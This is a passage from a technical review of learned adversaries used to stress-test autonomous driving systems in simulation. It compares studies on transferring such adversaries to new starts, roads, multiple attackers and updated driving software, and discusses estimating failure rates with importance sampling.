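Chang and colleagues compared the two approaches in a later paper from the same project. In the platoon scenario, the adversary leads a line of cars in a single lane. In the other scenario, it drives ahead of its victims on a multi-lane motorway. An attack succeeds if the run satisfies

$$\psi = \mathbf{F}\left(\bigvee_{i=1}^{N-1} \neg\varphi_i\right) \wedge \mathbf{G}\,\varphi_0, \qquad \varphi_i:\ d_{i,i+1} > d_{\text{safe}},$$

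where $\mathbf{F}$ stands for "at some point", the adversary is car 0, and $d_{i,i+1}$ is the distance between one car and the next. At some point, two of the victims must come too close to each other, but the adversary must always keep a safe distance from the car behind it. The attack therefore needs at least two victims. The lead car of Qin and colleagues could succeed by letting its follower run into it, which would count as a failure here.

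The robustness of an "and" is the smaller of its two parts' values, so a good attack has to do well on both. If two victims come 0.4 m closer than the safe distance while the adversary keeps 1.3 m more than it needs, the run's value is 0.4. If the adversary's margin is only 0.1 m, the value falls to 0.1, no matter how badly the victims crash.

The adversary observes 346 numbers from several simulated laser scanners (LiDAR), which measure the distances to surrounding objects. The input has the same length for any number of cars, which helps with new starts because the network can take in an extra car without being changed. But in a single lane, the first follower may hide the cars behind it, which are the ones that have to crash. If a hidden car starts 5 m farther back, the adversary may receive the same readings, in which case it can't adjust its attack.

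The reward also differs from that of Qin and colleagues:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} r_{\text{success}} & \text{if } t = T \text{ and } \rho > 0, \\ r_{\text{fail}} & \text{if } t = T \text{ and } \rho \le 0, \\ c_1\,(x_t - x_{t-1}) + c_2\,\dfrac{v_t}{v_{\max}} & \text{if } t < T. \end{cases}$$

Here $\rho$ is the robustness value of the attack formula, $x_t$ and $v_t$ are presumably the adversary's position along the road and its speed, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are weights. Only the sign of $\rho$ affects the final reward, and the adversary also gets a reward at every step for driving forward fast. The value of a start is therefore no longer its discounted robustness, so the theorems on transfer between starts with similar values don't apply to this adversary.

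Chang and colleagues report averages over four repetitions, measured over 1,000 samples, along with the time per simulation. If each sample is one simulation, the counts per hour follow directly:

| Scenario and method | Counterexamples per 1,000 samples | Seconds per simulation | Counterexamples per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon, cross-entropy | 528 | 3.6 | 528 |
| Platoon, SAC | 104 | 7.3 | 51 |
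| Multi-lane, cross-entropy | 118 | 2.2 | 193 |
| Multi-lane, SAC | 155 | 7.2 | 77 |

(The two figures in the first row agree because 1,000 simulations of 3.6 seconds take exactly an hour.)

Chang and colleagues describe SAC as more sample-efficient in the multi-lane scenario, where it found 31% more counterexamples per sample than cross-entropy search. But cross-entropy search found 2.5 times as many per hour. In the platoon scenario, cross-entropy search found five times as many per sample and ten times as many per hour. SAC's platoon results also varied greatly between repetitions, with an average of 104 and a standard deviation of 49.

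Chang and colleagues suggest that the platoon result may partly reflect how specific the scenario is and how strongly the script favours certain behaviour. The reward may also have contributed, because braking is the obvious way to cause a pile-up in a single lane, but the adversary loses reward at every step it drives slowly.

Chang and colleagues do not say whether SAC's 1,000 samples include its training. If the training came first, it adds to the time spent finding these counterexamples and makes SAC's hourly rate even lower. Reusing the trained policy from new starting positions could make up for that time, but they report no test of a frozen adversary on held-out positions.

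The 1,000 samples may have come close to testing a fixed adversary from new starting positions, though they aren't described that way. A Scenic program can draw a new placement for every run, so the samples may have begun from many different positions. If they did, and the adversary had stopped learning by then, its success rates from new positions would be 10.4% in the platoon and 15.5% on the multi-lane road. Chang and colleagues don't confirm either condition.

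Chang and colleagues did make large numbers of runs faster. They changed ScenicGym, which Kai Xu developed in a 2025 master's thesis to connect Scenic to reinforcement learning, so that it starts the simulator only once. With eight simulations in parallel, this raised the number of steps per second by 82.8% on a map of 84 road units and 47.8% on one of 200, but only 6% on one of 323. The change would therefore do little for a tester who wants to vary the starting positions on a large map.

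### Variety and realism of the failures

To measure how varied the counterexamples were, Chang and colleagues described each one by several features, such as the time until the collision, which cars hit each other and how often the adversary accelerated hard. They then calculated two scores, for which lower is better. They don't print the formulas, but for $n$ failures $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with $k$ features scaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard definitions are

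$$\text{dispersion} = \sup_{x \in [0,1]^k}\ \min_i \lVert x - x_i \rVert, \qquad \text{discrepancy} = \sup_B \left| \frac{\#\{x_i \in B\}}{n} - \text{vol}(B) \right|,$$

where $B$ is any box with one corner at the origin. *Dispersion* is the radius of the largest empty ball centred in the feature space, so it measures the biggest hole. *Discrepancy* compares the share of failures in each box with the share of the space that the box takes up, so it measures unevenness.

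Suppose impact speed is the only feature, and a search finds five failures at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Both scores are 0.1. If the search finds another 95 failures at 0.5, the dispersion stays at 0.1 because the largest hole is the same size. The discrepancy rises to 0.48 because only 2% of the failures now lie below 0.5, in the lower half of the range.

| Scenario and method | Dispersion | Discrepancy |
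|---|---|---|
| Platoon, cross-entropy | 0.954 | 0.111 |
| Platoon, SAC | 0.903 | 0.094 |
| Multi-lane, cross-entropy | 0.852 | 0.092 |
| Multi-lane, SAC | 0.830 | 0.147 |

SAC scores better than the cross-entropy search in three of the four comparisons. In the platoon scenario it does so with a fifth as many failures, which strengthens the result because extra failures can only lower the dispersion. Chang and colleagues cite these platoon scores when they conclude that SAC has slightly better coverage. But in the multi-lane scenario, SAC's discrepancy is 60% higher, and its advantage in dispersion is small enough to be due to chance, given only four repetitions. Its failures there seem to spread about as far as the cross-entropy search's but to cluster more.

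All the dispersion scores are high. Chang and colleagues list four features for the platoon. If each runs from 0 to 1, a single failure in the middle of the space would have a dispersion of 1, so hundreds of failures improved on that by less than 10%. Some combinations of features may be impossible, which would leave holes that no search could fill. The scores measure coverage of the ways the cars crash, so an adversary could score well from a single starting position.

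They also rated the quality of the failures with a risk score that combines the distance between the victims, their braking and their speed at the moment of collision. Higher scores are better. SAC scored 0.402 against 0.233 in the multi-lane scenario, but 0.113 against 0.174 in the platoon. To assess realism, they compared the adversary with an ordinary driver using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A lower value means more ordinary behaviour.

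SAC's divergence was lower in both scenarios (0.883 against 1.067 in the platoon and 0.009 against 0.087 on the multi-lane road), and Chang and colleagues conclude that its counterexamples are more realistic. The evidence for this is weak, because the standard deviations are roughly two to four times the differences (0.6 to 0.8 in the platoon and about 0.15 to 0.17 on the multi-lane road). At least one of the estimates was also probably negative, which a true divergence can't be, since four values of zero or more that average 0.009 could not have the reported standard deviation of 0.171.

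### How other studies choose their starts

Most other studies of learned adversaries in traffic don't test starting positions that were kept out of training either. Wachi (2019), in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained one or two cars to make a rule-based driver crash or arrive very late on a simulated coastal road. Sharif and Marijan (2021), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, used a T-junction in CARLA with one adversary and two driving systems that steer from camera images.

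Three later studies also trained vehicles to cause failures. *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning* (Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella, 2024) put one adversary ahead of one learned driver on a two-lane motorway. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan, Paras and Bera, 2025) replaced rule-based motorway traffic with learned adversaries. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) repeated an earlier comparison of reinforcement learning with random search, then tried to improve the learner.

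| Study | Starts in training | Starts in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachi | Drawn from an unspecified distribution | No separate set described | Driver failed in 78.1% of runs against one adversary and 84.5% against two |
| Sharif and Marijan | Fixed coordinates | The same coordinates | More collisions than without an adversary |
| Doreste and colleagues | Random lanes, speeds and positions | Fresh random draws | Failure in 95% of runs, against 39% with random actions |
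| Srinivasan and colleagues | Not described | Not described | Lower reward for the driving system; no failure rate |
| Giamattei and colleagues | Three fixed routes | No test after training | Improved learner beat random search on two routes |

Doreste and colleagues come closest to a sound test. They trained ten adversaries for 2,000 runs each, froze them, and ran each one from 20,000 random starts. The adversaries' success rates ranged from 90% to 100%, with an average of 95%. That average was higher than the 91% near the end of training because a frozen adversary no longer tries random actions, so the difference does not measure a generalisation gap. The test also covers only interpolation, since training and testing used the same kind of random start.

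Doreste and colleagues also used very dangerous starts. They report that the cars began 0.5 m to 2 m apart, at 20 to 30 m/s. At 25 m/s, the normal driver modelled by Kesting and colleagues would keep a gap of nearly 40 m, so it isn't surprising that even random actions caused a failure in 39% of runs. Doreste and colleagues then retrained the driving system against the frozen adversary. The system learned to slow to the minimum speed, and its failure rate fell to zero. This suggests that the collisions were avoidable, which few of these studies check.

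But the zero is hard to reconcile with the reported distances. If both cars' lanes and speeds were independent and uniformly random, about 7% of starts would put the follower behind a much slower car in its lane, too close to avoid contact even if it braked at 1 $g$ immediately. The cars probably started farther apart than the paper states, or at more similar speeds. The 95% is difficult to interpret without the exact distribution of starts.

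Wachi's work is more useful for its training method than as evidence of transfer. Adversaries rewarded only for causing a failure succeeded in at least 98% of runs, but they crashed themselves about as often. Wachi therefore added a reward for driving well. With this simple combination of rewards, one adversary made the driver fail in only 5.4% of runs, barely more than the 3.4% caused by a car trained only to drive well.

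Wachi made three changes that together raised the rate to 78.1%, while the adversary failed in only 2.8% of runs. The program stored runs with and without a failure separately and drew a set share of training examples from each, so that the adversaries kept learning from the few failures. After each failure, it re-ran the simulation with fewer adversaries to find which ones had caused it. It then gave those adversaries most of their reward for the moments when they were close to the driver. Failures can also be rare when the starting positions vary widely, so these methods could help there too, but Wachi doesn't report how success varied with the starting positions.

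Sharif and Marijan's experiment made it easy for the adversary to memorise, because all three cars had the same starting coordinates in training and testing, and the adversary learned from images in only 101 runs. It did generalise from attacking one driving system in training to attacking two together. Without an adversary, neither system hit another car. With the more effective adversary, their scores for collisions with cars rose to 0.55 and 0.40. These scores average an error rate within each run, so they don't mean that 55% and 40% of runs ended in a crash.

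The comparison also has no naive adversary. The driving systems had trained without a third car at the junction, so an ordinary car there might have confused them as well. Srinivasan and colleagues leave a similar doubt, because they measure the adversary's success by the drop in the driving system's reward. The reward includes a speed bonus, so it can also fall when the system is just stuck behind slow traffic.

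### When random search does as well

MORLOT uses Q-learning to control the vehicle in front, a pedestrian and the weather. In the original 2023 study, Haq and colleagues found that it beat random search at making TransFuser, a learned driving system, break its requirements in CARLA. Giamattei and colleagues re-examined MORLOT and found that random search had run with a setting that recognised collisions only from calculated distances and missed most of them.

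Giamattei and colleagues ran each method 20 times on each of three routes, with four hours per run. On the left-turn route, random search found an average of 5.5 violations with the original setting and 15.35 with access to the simulator's collision sensors, compared with 16.35 for MORLOT. On the other two routes, random search with the sensors came just as close to MORLOT, and none of the differences in how many requirements the two methods broke was statistically significant.

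MORLOT learned so little partly because its table had a separate row for every combination of 19 quantities, most of them continuous. A car at 12.00 m/s and one at 12.01 m/s would have different rows, and anything the adversary learned in one would not help it in the other. The table grew almost in proportion to the number of steps, which means the adversary hardly ever returned to a situation it knew. Such a table can't generalise from one run to the next, let alone to a start several metres away.

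Giamattei and colleagues switched to deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network that can treat similar situations alike, and gave the adversary the single goal of making TransFuser hit the vehicle in front. On the straight and right-turn routes, the adversary then found about twice as many violations as random search. On these routes, it learned to drive the vehicle in front into obstacles at the side of the road, so that the vehicle's tail stuck out into the lane and TransFuser hit it.

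On the left-turn route, the same method found fewer violations than random search, partly because the adversary was rewarded for getting close to TransFuser even when this didn't lead to a collision. The starting position also mattered. Only 4 of the 17 possible actions affect the throttle or steering of the vehicle in front, and random ones often cancel out, so under random search the vehicle mostly drives straight ahead. On this route, it kept hitting an obstacle directly in line with its starting point. If it had started a few metres to one side, it might have missed the obstacle, and random search might have lost its advantage. Giamattei and colleagues kept the starting point fixed, so their ranking of the two methods may hold only for that start.

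## New roads, more vehicles and other driving systems

Engineers may want to use a working adversary on a roundabout, run several copies of it in the same traffic, or test a newer version of the driving software with it. These are larger changes than moving a car a few metres, and the meaning of a good result depends on whether the researchers trained the adversary further. If they left it unchanged, a good result shows that its ability to cause failures carried over. If they fine-tuned it (trained it further on the new task), the result shows how much less training it needed than a new adversary would. Other methods compute a new attack for every scene, so only the search method carries over.

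### One adversary on three kinds of road

In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested an adversary on roads very different from those it was trained on. Their method, CARS, takes over cars in recorded traffic. They trained it on nuScenes, a collection of city drives in Boston and Singapore, then ran it without retraining on drone recordings of motorways in four Chinese cities (AD4CHE) and of a German roundabout (RounD).

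In Qin and colleagues' method, the lead car is the attacker throughout. In a new arrangement of traffic, a car chosen in advance may never get near its target, so CARS updates its ranking of the surrounding cars at every step. For each car it computes 13 quantities, such as the distance to the system under test, the closing speed, the time to collision and the change in distance over the last five steps. A classifier made of many small decision trees uses these to estimate the probability that the car is a threat. A new car becomes the attacker only after it has ranked first for five steps in a row (half a second), because otherwise the role could jump back and forth between cars.

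In 135 validation cases with a labelled attacker, the classifier ranked that car first in 83.0% and among the top three in 97.8%. Most runs keep the same attacker throughout, but in 12% to 16% the attacker has to change. Nearly all the 13 quantities are measured relative to the system under test, which should help on new roads for the same reason that relative positions helped Koren and colleagues' pedestrian.

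The chosen car follows a *diffusion policy*, a network that starts from random numbers and removes the noise in stages until it has a plausible two-second sequence of accelerations and turning rates. At each point in the sequence, the network outputs a mixture of eight bell curves instead of one. If a driver might swerve either left or right, a single curve tends to center on the average, which is straight ahead. With a single curve, the adversary caused about 62 collisions on nuScenes, compared with 408 for the full version.

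After the network had learned from recorded traffic, Xiao and colleagues tuned it with PPO. The adversary earns reward for closing in lengthwise or sideways and for being close sideways. It also gets a bonus for a collision and a penalty for taking long. The reward has no term for fault, although Xiao and colleagues describe the method as optimising for collisions that are the driving system's fault. The reward does encourage a steady approach, which probably helps because it gives a careful driver time to brake.

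Xiao and colleagues assess fault by replaying each collision with a careful-driver model in place of the system under test. The adversary repeats its recorded movements, while the tested car stays on its recorded path and can only slow down. The main driver model, the Fuzzy Safety Model from UN Regulation 157, reacts after 0.75 seconds and brakes at up to 4 m/s² as a precaution or up to 6 m/s² when a collision is imminent. If the model avoids the crash, the collision counts as attributable to the system under test. They repeat the check with a Japanese driver model, CC-JP, and with the RSS rules.

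| Roads and system under test | Collisions | Attributable collisions | Share, Fuzzy Safety Model | Share, CC-JP | Share, RSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City streets, planner used in training | 408 | 362 | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |
| City streets, simpler diffusion planner | about 180 | 158 | 87.8% | 80.0% | 96.7% |
| City streets, CTG planner | about 315 | 271 | 86.0% | 80.0% | 92.4% |
| Motorways | about 470 | 359 | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
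| Roundabout | about 927 | 533 | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% |

(The approximate totals come from dividing the attributable collisions by their share.)

All these percentages are shares of collisions, not of runs. Xiao and colleagues do not report the total number of runs, so the adversary's success rate is unknown on every road. The 408 collisions on city streets could have come from 500 runs or from 5,000. An adversary that caused only one collision in a thousand runs would score 100% if that collision was attributable.

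Against the other two planners, the share of attributable collisions fell by less than 3 percentage points, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that CARS doesn't depend on the planner's design. But the number of collisions fell from 408 to about 180 against the simpler diffusion planner and 315 against the other. If all three planners faced the same starts, the adversary caused 56% and 23% fewer collisions, respectively. The drop was larger against the simpler planner even though it is the more similar of the two to the planner used in training. The simpler planner may be harder to crash into. To find out, the researchers would have to train a new adversary against each planner and compare it with the frozen one.

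An attack that steers along a curve to intercept its target caused more collisions on nuScenes than CARS did, about 573, but only 121 of them were attributable. In those runs, the attacking car broke physical limits on acceleration, jerk or cornering in 73% of time steps on average, compared with 0.04% for CARS.

### Why the roundabout is harder

The share of attributable collisions falls by 31 points between the city streets and the roundabout. One cause is the way the careful-driver model works. It brakes only if four conditions hold at once:

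- the other car is completely ahead, with its rear bumper beyond the front bumper of the replaced car
- the other car is moving sideways towards the replaced car's path
- the replaced car is the faster of the two along its own direction of travel
- the other car will reach the path before the replaced car has passed.

At a roundabout, cars often approach from the side. If a car enters alongside the car under test, the first condition fails and the model doesn't brake. The replay then reproduces the original crash, and the collision counts as unavoidable, even though a human driver might have braked or steered away. CC-JP and RSS can't steer in these replays either, so their lower scores on the roundabout are not independent evidence that the crashes were unavoidable.

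Xiao and colleagues prove that the model's score is a lower bound on how many crashes a driver could have avoided. Any crash the model avoids was avoidable, and a driver who could steer might have avoided others. The bound holds only because the adversary repeats its recorded movements in the replay. An adversary that could react might have hit some of the drivers who avoided a crash.

The conflicts on the roundabout also seem harder. Of the attributable collisions there, 15.8% required the driver model to brake close to its emergency limit, compared with 7.2% on city streets. The adversary drove less plausibly on the roundabout, breaking the physical limits in 2.32% of time steps. If the planner under test had learned only from city streets, it was on unfamiliar roads too, which could account for some of the 927 collisions. So the 57.5% reflects the adversary, the planner and the driver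 model together, and these results can't separate their effects.

The motorway result has a different problem, which is that the adversary hardly attacked. Its peak acceleration there averaged only 0.45 m/s² (less than 2 km/h per second), against 2.26 m/s² on city streets and 3.29 m/s² on the roundabout. The planner may have been driving into slow traffic without much help from the adversary. A run with a naive adversary would have shown how many of the 470 collisions needed an attack.

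### From one attacker to sixteen

CARS uses only one attacker at a time. In *WorldOcc*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) also trained an adversary with one attacking road user per run, but then let the frozen network control up to 16 at once.

WorldOcc is a simulator that divides the space around a car into 40 cm cubes and labels what fills each one. It plays back nuScenes drives of about 20 seconds, and it can remove a recorded road user and redraw it wherever a policy steers it. The adversary is a small network that observes its own state and the scene around it and picks a point to aim for. It earns 20 points for hitting the car under test and 2 points for each metre it gets closer to that car. It loses 10 points if it leaves the car's sensing range, and up to 1 point per time step when its own safety brake has to stop it.

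In each training run, one road user is chosen at random as the attacker from those near enough to reach the car, so the network is trained from many positions. In the test, every attacker uses a copy of this network, but they share no reward or plan. Each can observe the others as objects in the scene, but in training the surrounding traffic only followed its recorded movements.

Feng and colleagues started the attackers either all together or at different times. With 16 attackers, the car under test collided in 46% of runs when they started together and in 74% when they were staggered. The 46% figure is lower partly because only about four road users are usually within reach at any one moment.

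The car in these runs follows its recorded path whatever the other vehicles do, so the percentages don't measure how well a driving system would cope. Feng and colleagues did not check whether the collisions were avoidable.

Their benchmark gives collision counts for each number of staggered attackers. I convert them here to percentages of its 150 scenes:

| Attackers | Car on its recorded path | Planner that observes only its own motion | Planner that drives straight ahead |
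|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7% | 44.4% | 16.0% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 44.5% | 15.6% |
| 4 | 21.6% | 44.5% | 16.7% |
| 8 | 28.5% | 44.1% | 17.2% |
| 16 | 33.6% | 43.6% | 17.1% |

The 33.6% is less than half the 74% from the other experiment, although the car and the schedule are the same. The benchmark doesn't count contacts that cover less than a tenth of the car's footprint, which may explain part of the difference. The two sets of figures shouldn't be combined, but the benchmark still shows how the rate grows.

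The collision rate grows much more slowly than the number of attackers. If each attacker independently had a 9.7% chance of causing a collision, 16 of them would cause one in about 81% of runs. Some scenes may be safe from any number of attackers, and many won't have 16 road users within reach of the tested car. The attackers may also get in each other's way, since training with a single attacker doesn't teach them not to.

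Adding vehicles also lowers the car's score when they drive like ordinary traffic. Feng and colleagues trained a second policy to imitate ordinary traffic and ran it with the same numbers of vehicles as the adversary. Their overall score runs from 0 to 1 and combines safety, comfort and the share of the route completed. For the car on its recorded path, going from one staggered vehicle to 16 lowered the score from 0.810 to 0.627 with the adversary, and from 0.832 to 0.717 with the ordinary policy. The drop with the ordinary policy was nearly two thirds as large as the drop with the adversary.

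The other two planners have almost constant collision rates because their runs end early. The planner that observes only its own motion lasts about four seconds on average and strays too far from the recorded route in about half of its runs. The one that drives straight ahead strays too far in about three quarters of its runs. Runs often end before the later attackers start, so these rates don't measure what extra attackers can do.

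### New versions of the driving system

Developers often update driving software, and an old counterexample may not work on the new version. The bisimulation theorem of Qin and colleagues guarantees that it still makes the car fail, but only when the update barely changes how the car moves. In *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) studied how much an old adversary helps in training a new one after larger updates.

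They used two settings, both with random starts. In the first, the system under test crosses a grid towards a reward while an adversary tries to collide with it. In the second, a car driven by IDM approaches a crossing pedestrian, who is the adversary, but the car has a blind spot. For each setting they built two series of systems:

| Setting | Systems that improve | Systems that differ |
|---|---|---|
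| Grid | Ten versions saved while the system was learning | Different walls and rewards, each with its own best policy |
| Pedestrian crossing | Ten versions, with a blind spot that narrows from 30° to 6° | Nine cars with blind spots in different directions, picked to be as unlike as possible |

At a distance of 20 m, the narrowing blind spot goes from about 11 m wide to about 2 m. A pedestrian who learned to walk through its middle may still succeed against the later versions, but one who relied on its edge has to learn something new.

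Their main method keeps all the old adversaries and learns when to trust each one. The old adversaries are deep Q-networks, and the new one combines their estimates of each action's value with those of a fresh network:

$$\hat Q(s) = w_0(s)\,\hat Q_{\text{new}}(s) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i(s)\,\hat Q_i(s).$$

A small *attention network* sets the weights $w_i(s)$, which add up to 1, separately for each state $s$. If an old adversary still works in most states, the attention network can give it more weight there and give the fresh network more weight elsewhere. If none of the old adversaries works, it can give the fresh network all the weight.

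When two driving systems fail in different places, an adversary trained against one may use the right kind of attack on the other but in the wrong place. Corso and Kochenderfer therefore tested a second version that also learns to transform the state before passing it to each old network, and to transform the action values the network outputs. For example, if one car's blind spot is on the left and another's is on the right, mirroring the state could make the old attack usable again.

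They compared both versions with simple fine-tuning, in which only the last layer of the previous network keeps learning, and with training from scratch. They measured the improvement before any new training (initial gain), how well the adversary does at the end (final performance), and the number of training steps it needs to get close to the best result of training from scratch.

The initial gain was positive in all four series, and smallest for the grids that differed. It is the only one of the three measurements that involves frozen adversaries, but it compares them with an untrained network. Such a network is very easy to beat, so the gain doesn't show how close the old adversary came to a newly trained one.

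Fine-tuning then ended below training from scratch in every series except the one with the narrowing blind spot, three of the four. Corso and Kochenderfer suggest that the earlier layers had not learned features useful for the new system. The last layer is also very small. In the pedestrian setting it has 16 inputs and five outputs, so fine-tuning could adjust only about 85 numbers. Training the whole network further might give a better result, so this is evidence against fine-tuning only the last layer, not against fine-tuning in general. When fine-tuning did reach the target, it needed fewer steps than training from scratch.

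The attention method did much better, cutting training steps for the improving systems by up to 50% on the grid and by more than a factor of ten in some of the driving tasks. On the grids that differed, the basic version needed more steps than training from scratch, but the version with transformations needed up to 50% fewer. Both versions could also reach a better final result than training from scratch.

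These savings do not include the training of the old adversaries, which is fair if the developer had to test each earlier version anyway. The new adversary still trained for up to three million steps in these experiments, so the benefit differs from that of running a frozen adversary, which needs no further training.

### Attacks computed afresh for each scene

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, report failures across several driving systems and two collections of recorded traffic. Their method, E², uses a frozen diffusion model of ordinary traffic, but it works out a new attack for every scene:

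1. It simulates the scene with the current driving system and ordinary traffic.
2. It calculates the time to collision for every pair of road users and picks out those that are repeatedly part of a dangerous group.
3. A small language model removes any that couldn't plausibly interfere, such as parked cars.
4. The method steers the diffusion model so that the remaining road users move towards a collision, while the others keep driving normally.

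In one comparison, attackers chosen at random caused a collision in 28.6% of runs, while attackers chosen by the full procedure did so in 53.6%. This supports repeatedly choosing the attacker as the traffic changes, as CARS does.

Guo and colleagues tested three driving systems. The collision rate was 51.4% for both IDM and a rule-based planner that follows lanes, and 25.7% for BITS, a partly learned planner. The lane-following planner mostly had side impacts, while IDM's crashes were spread almost evenly over the front, side and rear. BITS crashed less often but at a much higher relative speed, 19.7 m/s compared with about 2 m/s for the others.

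The method observes each system's behaviour in the scene before it plans the attack, so this result shows that the search adapts to each system, not that an attack learned against one system works on another. The rates are also imprecise. They equal 18/35 and 9/35, so they may come from as few as 35 runs, in which case their 95% intervals would overlap (36% to 67% and 14% to 42%).

Guo and colleagues tested E² on new roads, using a second collection of scenes called nuPlan, without retraining the traffic model. The collision rate rose from 60.3% to 78.6%. A rival method's rate rose by a similar amount, from 37.1% to 57.1%, so the nuPlan scenes were probably just easier to turn into crashes.

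*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* also builds its attacks scene by scene, adjusting the paths of background vehicles to block the driving system's view and its room to manoeuvre. It reports about 32% more severe collision cases than earlier methods, averaged across several learned driving systems. Like the E² results, this is evidence about a search method.

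### Which changes cost the most

The largest measured loss comes from letting the driving system react. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, an adversary that its developers fine-tune against a driving system as that system learns. For each scene it proposes several paths for the attacking car, ranks them by how badly the driving system would do, and learns to propose more of the harmful ones. CAT is an earlier method that also picks attack paths scene by scene. The table gives the share of scenes that ended in a collision:

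| Traffic | Car replaying its recorded path | IDM | Learned driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic, no adversary | not reported | 19.0% | 16.8% |
| CAT | 90.1% | 43.1% | 36.8% |
| ADV-0 | 91.1% | 45.8% | 40.7% |

Both methods cause about half as many collisions, or fewer, when the car can react. A path aimed at the car's recorded position misses if the car has slowed down. IDM also crashes in 19.0% of the same scenes in ordinary recorded traffic, so the attack does not cause all of the remaining collisions.

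Fine-tuning the adversary has a much smaller effect. It lowered the learned driver's reward by 4.9%, or by 2.5% if the driver had trained against a fine-tuned adversary. An engineer who has tested an adversary only on replayed traffic should therefore worry more about whether the next driving system reacts than about whether the adversary has been fine-tuned against it.

In the tests with a frozen adversary, the share of attributable collisions fell most on the roundabout, by 31 points, compared with 12 points on the motorways and 1 to 3 with the new planners. Xiao and colleagues did not publish success rates, which could change this order, because the new planners may have more than halved the number of collisions while hardly affecting the share. Of all these changes, only adding attackers clearly made failures more common, but when the car followed its recorded path, 16 attackers led to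 only about 3.5 times as many collisions as one.

Of the work discussed here, only Corso and Kochenderfer compared reused adversaries with adversaries trained from scratch on the same new system. When a reused adversary finds few failures, this comparison shows whether the adversary is weak or the driving system is safe. Nobody has yet reported it for CARS on the roundabout, where it would be most useful.

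## Estimating how often the system fails

An adversary can make a driving system crash in almost every run, even if the system hardly ever crashes otherwise. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in simulation. A second vehicle cut in ahead of the truck, while sensor errors shifted where the truck perceived that vehicle to be. With random errors, the truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs. When an adversary trained by adaptive stress testing chose the errors, the truck crashed in 94.6% of 300 runs.

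Warner and colleagues then froze the adversary and made the cut-in distance 5 m longer or shorter. The truck crashed in all 100 runs at each new distance, so the adversary still worked after this small change. It may not have needed to react to the new positions, because fixed sequences of errors reconstructed from earlier failures also caused crashes in every scenario they tried.

None of these percentages is the truck's failure rate. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs, so a tester can be 95% confident that they would cause a crash in fewer than 0.15% of these cut-ins. The adversary caused far more crashes because it chose very unusual errors. The natural logarithm of their probability averaged −2,870, compared with −1,491 for a second method that looks for likely failures, and each point lower means the errors are about 2.7 times less likely.

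A failure rate is an average over ordinary traffic, in which each starting position and manoeuvre occurs as often as it does on the road. An adversary replaces ordinary behaviour with harmful behaviour, and the tester may also have chosen starting positions that make failure easier. Corso and colleagues therefore treat estimating the probability of failure as a separate task from finding failures, and estimation is the one they call important for certification.

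### Weighting the starts

Suppose that 1% of starts are risky and the driving system fails from them 20% of the time, while it fails from the rest 0.01% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) The failure rate is

$$0.01 \times 0.20 + 0.99 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.0021,$$

or 0.21%. A tester who draws 1,000 starts as they occur in traffic would see only about two failures, too few for a precise estimate.

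*Importance sampling* lets the tester run the risky starts more often and corrects for this afterwards. If a start $x$ comes up with probability $p(x)$ in traffic and $q(x)$ in the test, each failure from it counts with the weight $p(x)/q(x)$:

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,C_i,$$

where $C_i$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. Suppose the tester gives half of the 1,000 runs to the risky starts. About 100 of those 500 runs fail, each with a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so they add 2 to the sum. A failure from an ordinary start has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, but only 0.05 of them occur on average, which adds 0.1. Dividing 2.1 by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 0.21%, although 10% of the runs failed.

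Now suppose that the ordinary starts fail 0.2% of the time. The overall failure rate is then 0.40%, and half of all failures come from ordinary starts. An adversary that works only on the risky starts finds the same failures as before and misses the other half. Reweighting the runs can't correct this, because importance sampling requires $q(x)$ to be above zero wherever a failure is possible. Even the tester who gives 500 runs to the ordinary starts has a 37% chance of seeing no failure there and reporting a failure rate of about 0.20%.

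The method also needs $p(x)$, which has to come from traffic data. Koren and Kochenderfer drew their crosswalk starts uniformly from a range, but real pedestrians and cars don't arrive that way. To convert a success rate on these starts into one for ordinary traffic, a tester would have to reweight every start, and the adversary would still be controlling how the pedestrian behaves.

### Learning from weaker versions

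A tester who wants to concentrate on risky starts first has to know which ones they are. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a network to predict this from the failures of earlier versions of the system under test. They tried it on a program that drives a simulated racing car and on one that keeps a simulated humanoid standing. The method has four steps:

1. While the system is still learning, the tester records how each run began, how far training had progressed and whether the run failed.
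2. A network learns from these records to predict the probability of failure.
3. For the finished system, the tester draws many possible starts (1,000 for the car and 10,000 for the humanoid) and runs only the one with the highest prediction.
4. The tester repeats the third step until the system fails.

The prediction is also a value function. If an adversary chooses the start, does nothing during the run, and receives an undiscounted reward of 1 for a failure, its expected reward from a given start is the probability of failure from that start.

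The earlier versions are useful because the finished ones hardly ever fail. The median humanoid failed once in 110,000 runs, so 300,000 runs, about as many as its training took, would have produced only about three failures to learn from. An earlier version that falls a hundred times as often from the same poses gives the network a hundred times as many. The network may still misjudge how much safer the finished version is overall. But if this error multiplies every prediction by the same number, it doesn't change which start ranks highest, and it cancels out when the tester uses the predictions to estimate the failure rate.

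Uesato and colleagues tested five systems of each kind and counted the average number of runs needed to find a failure:

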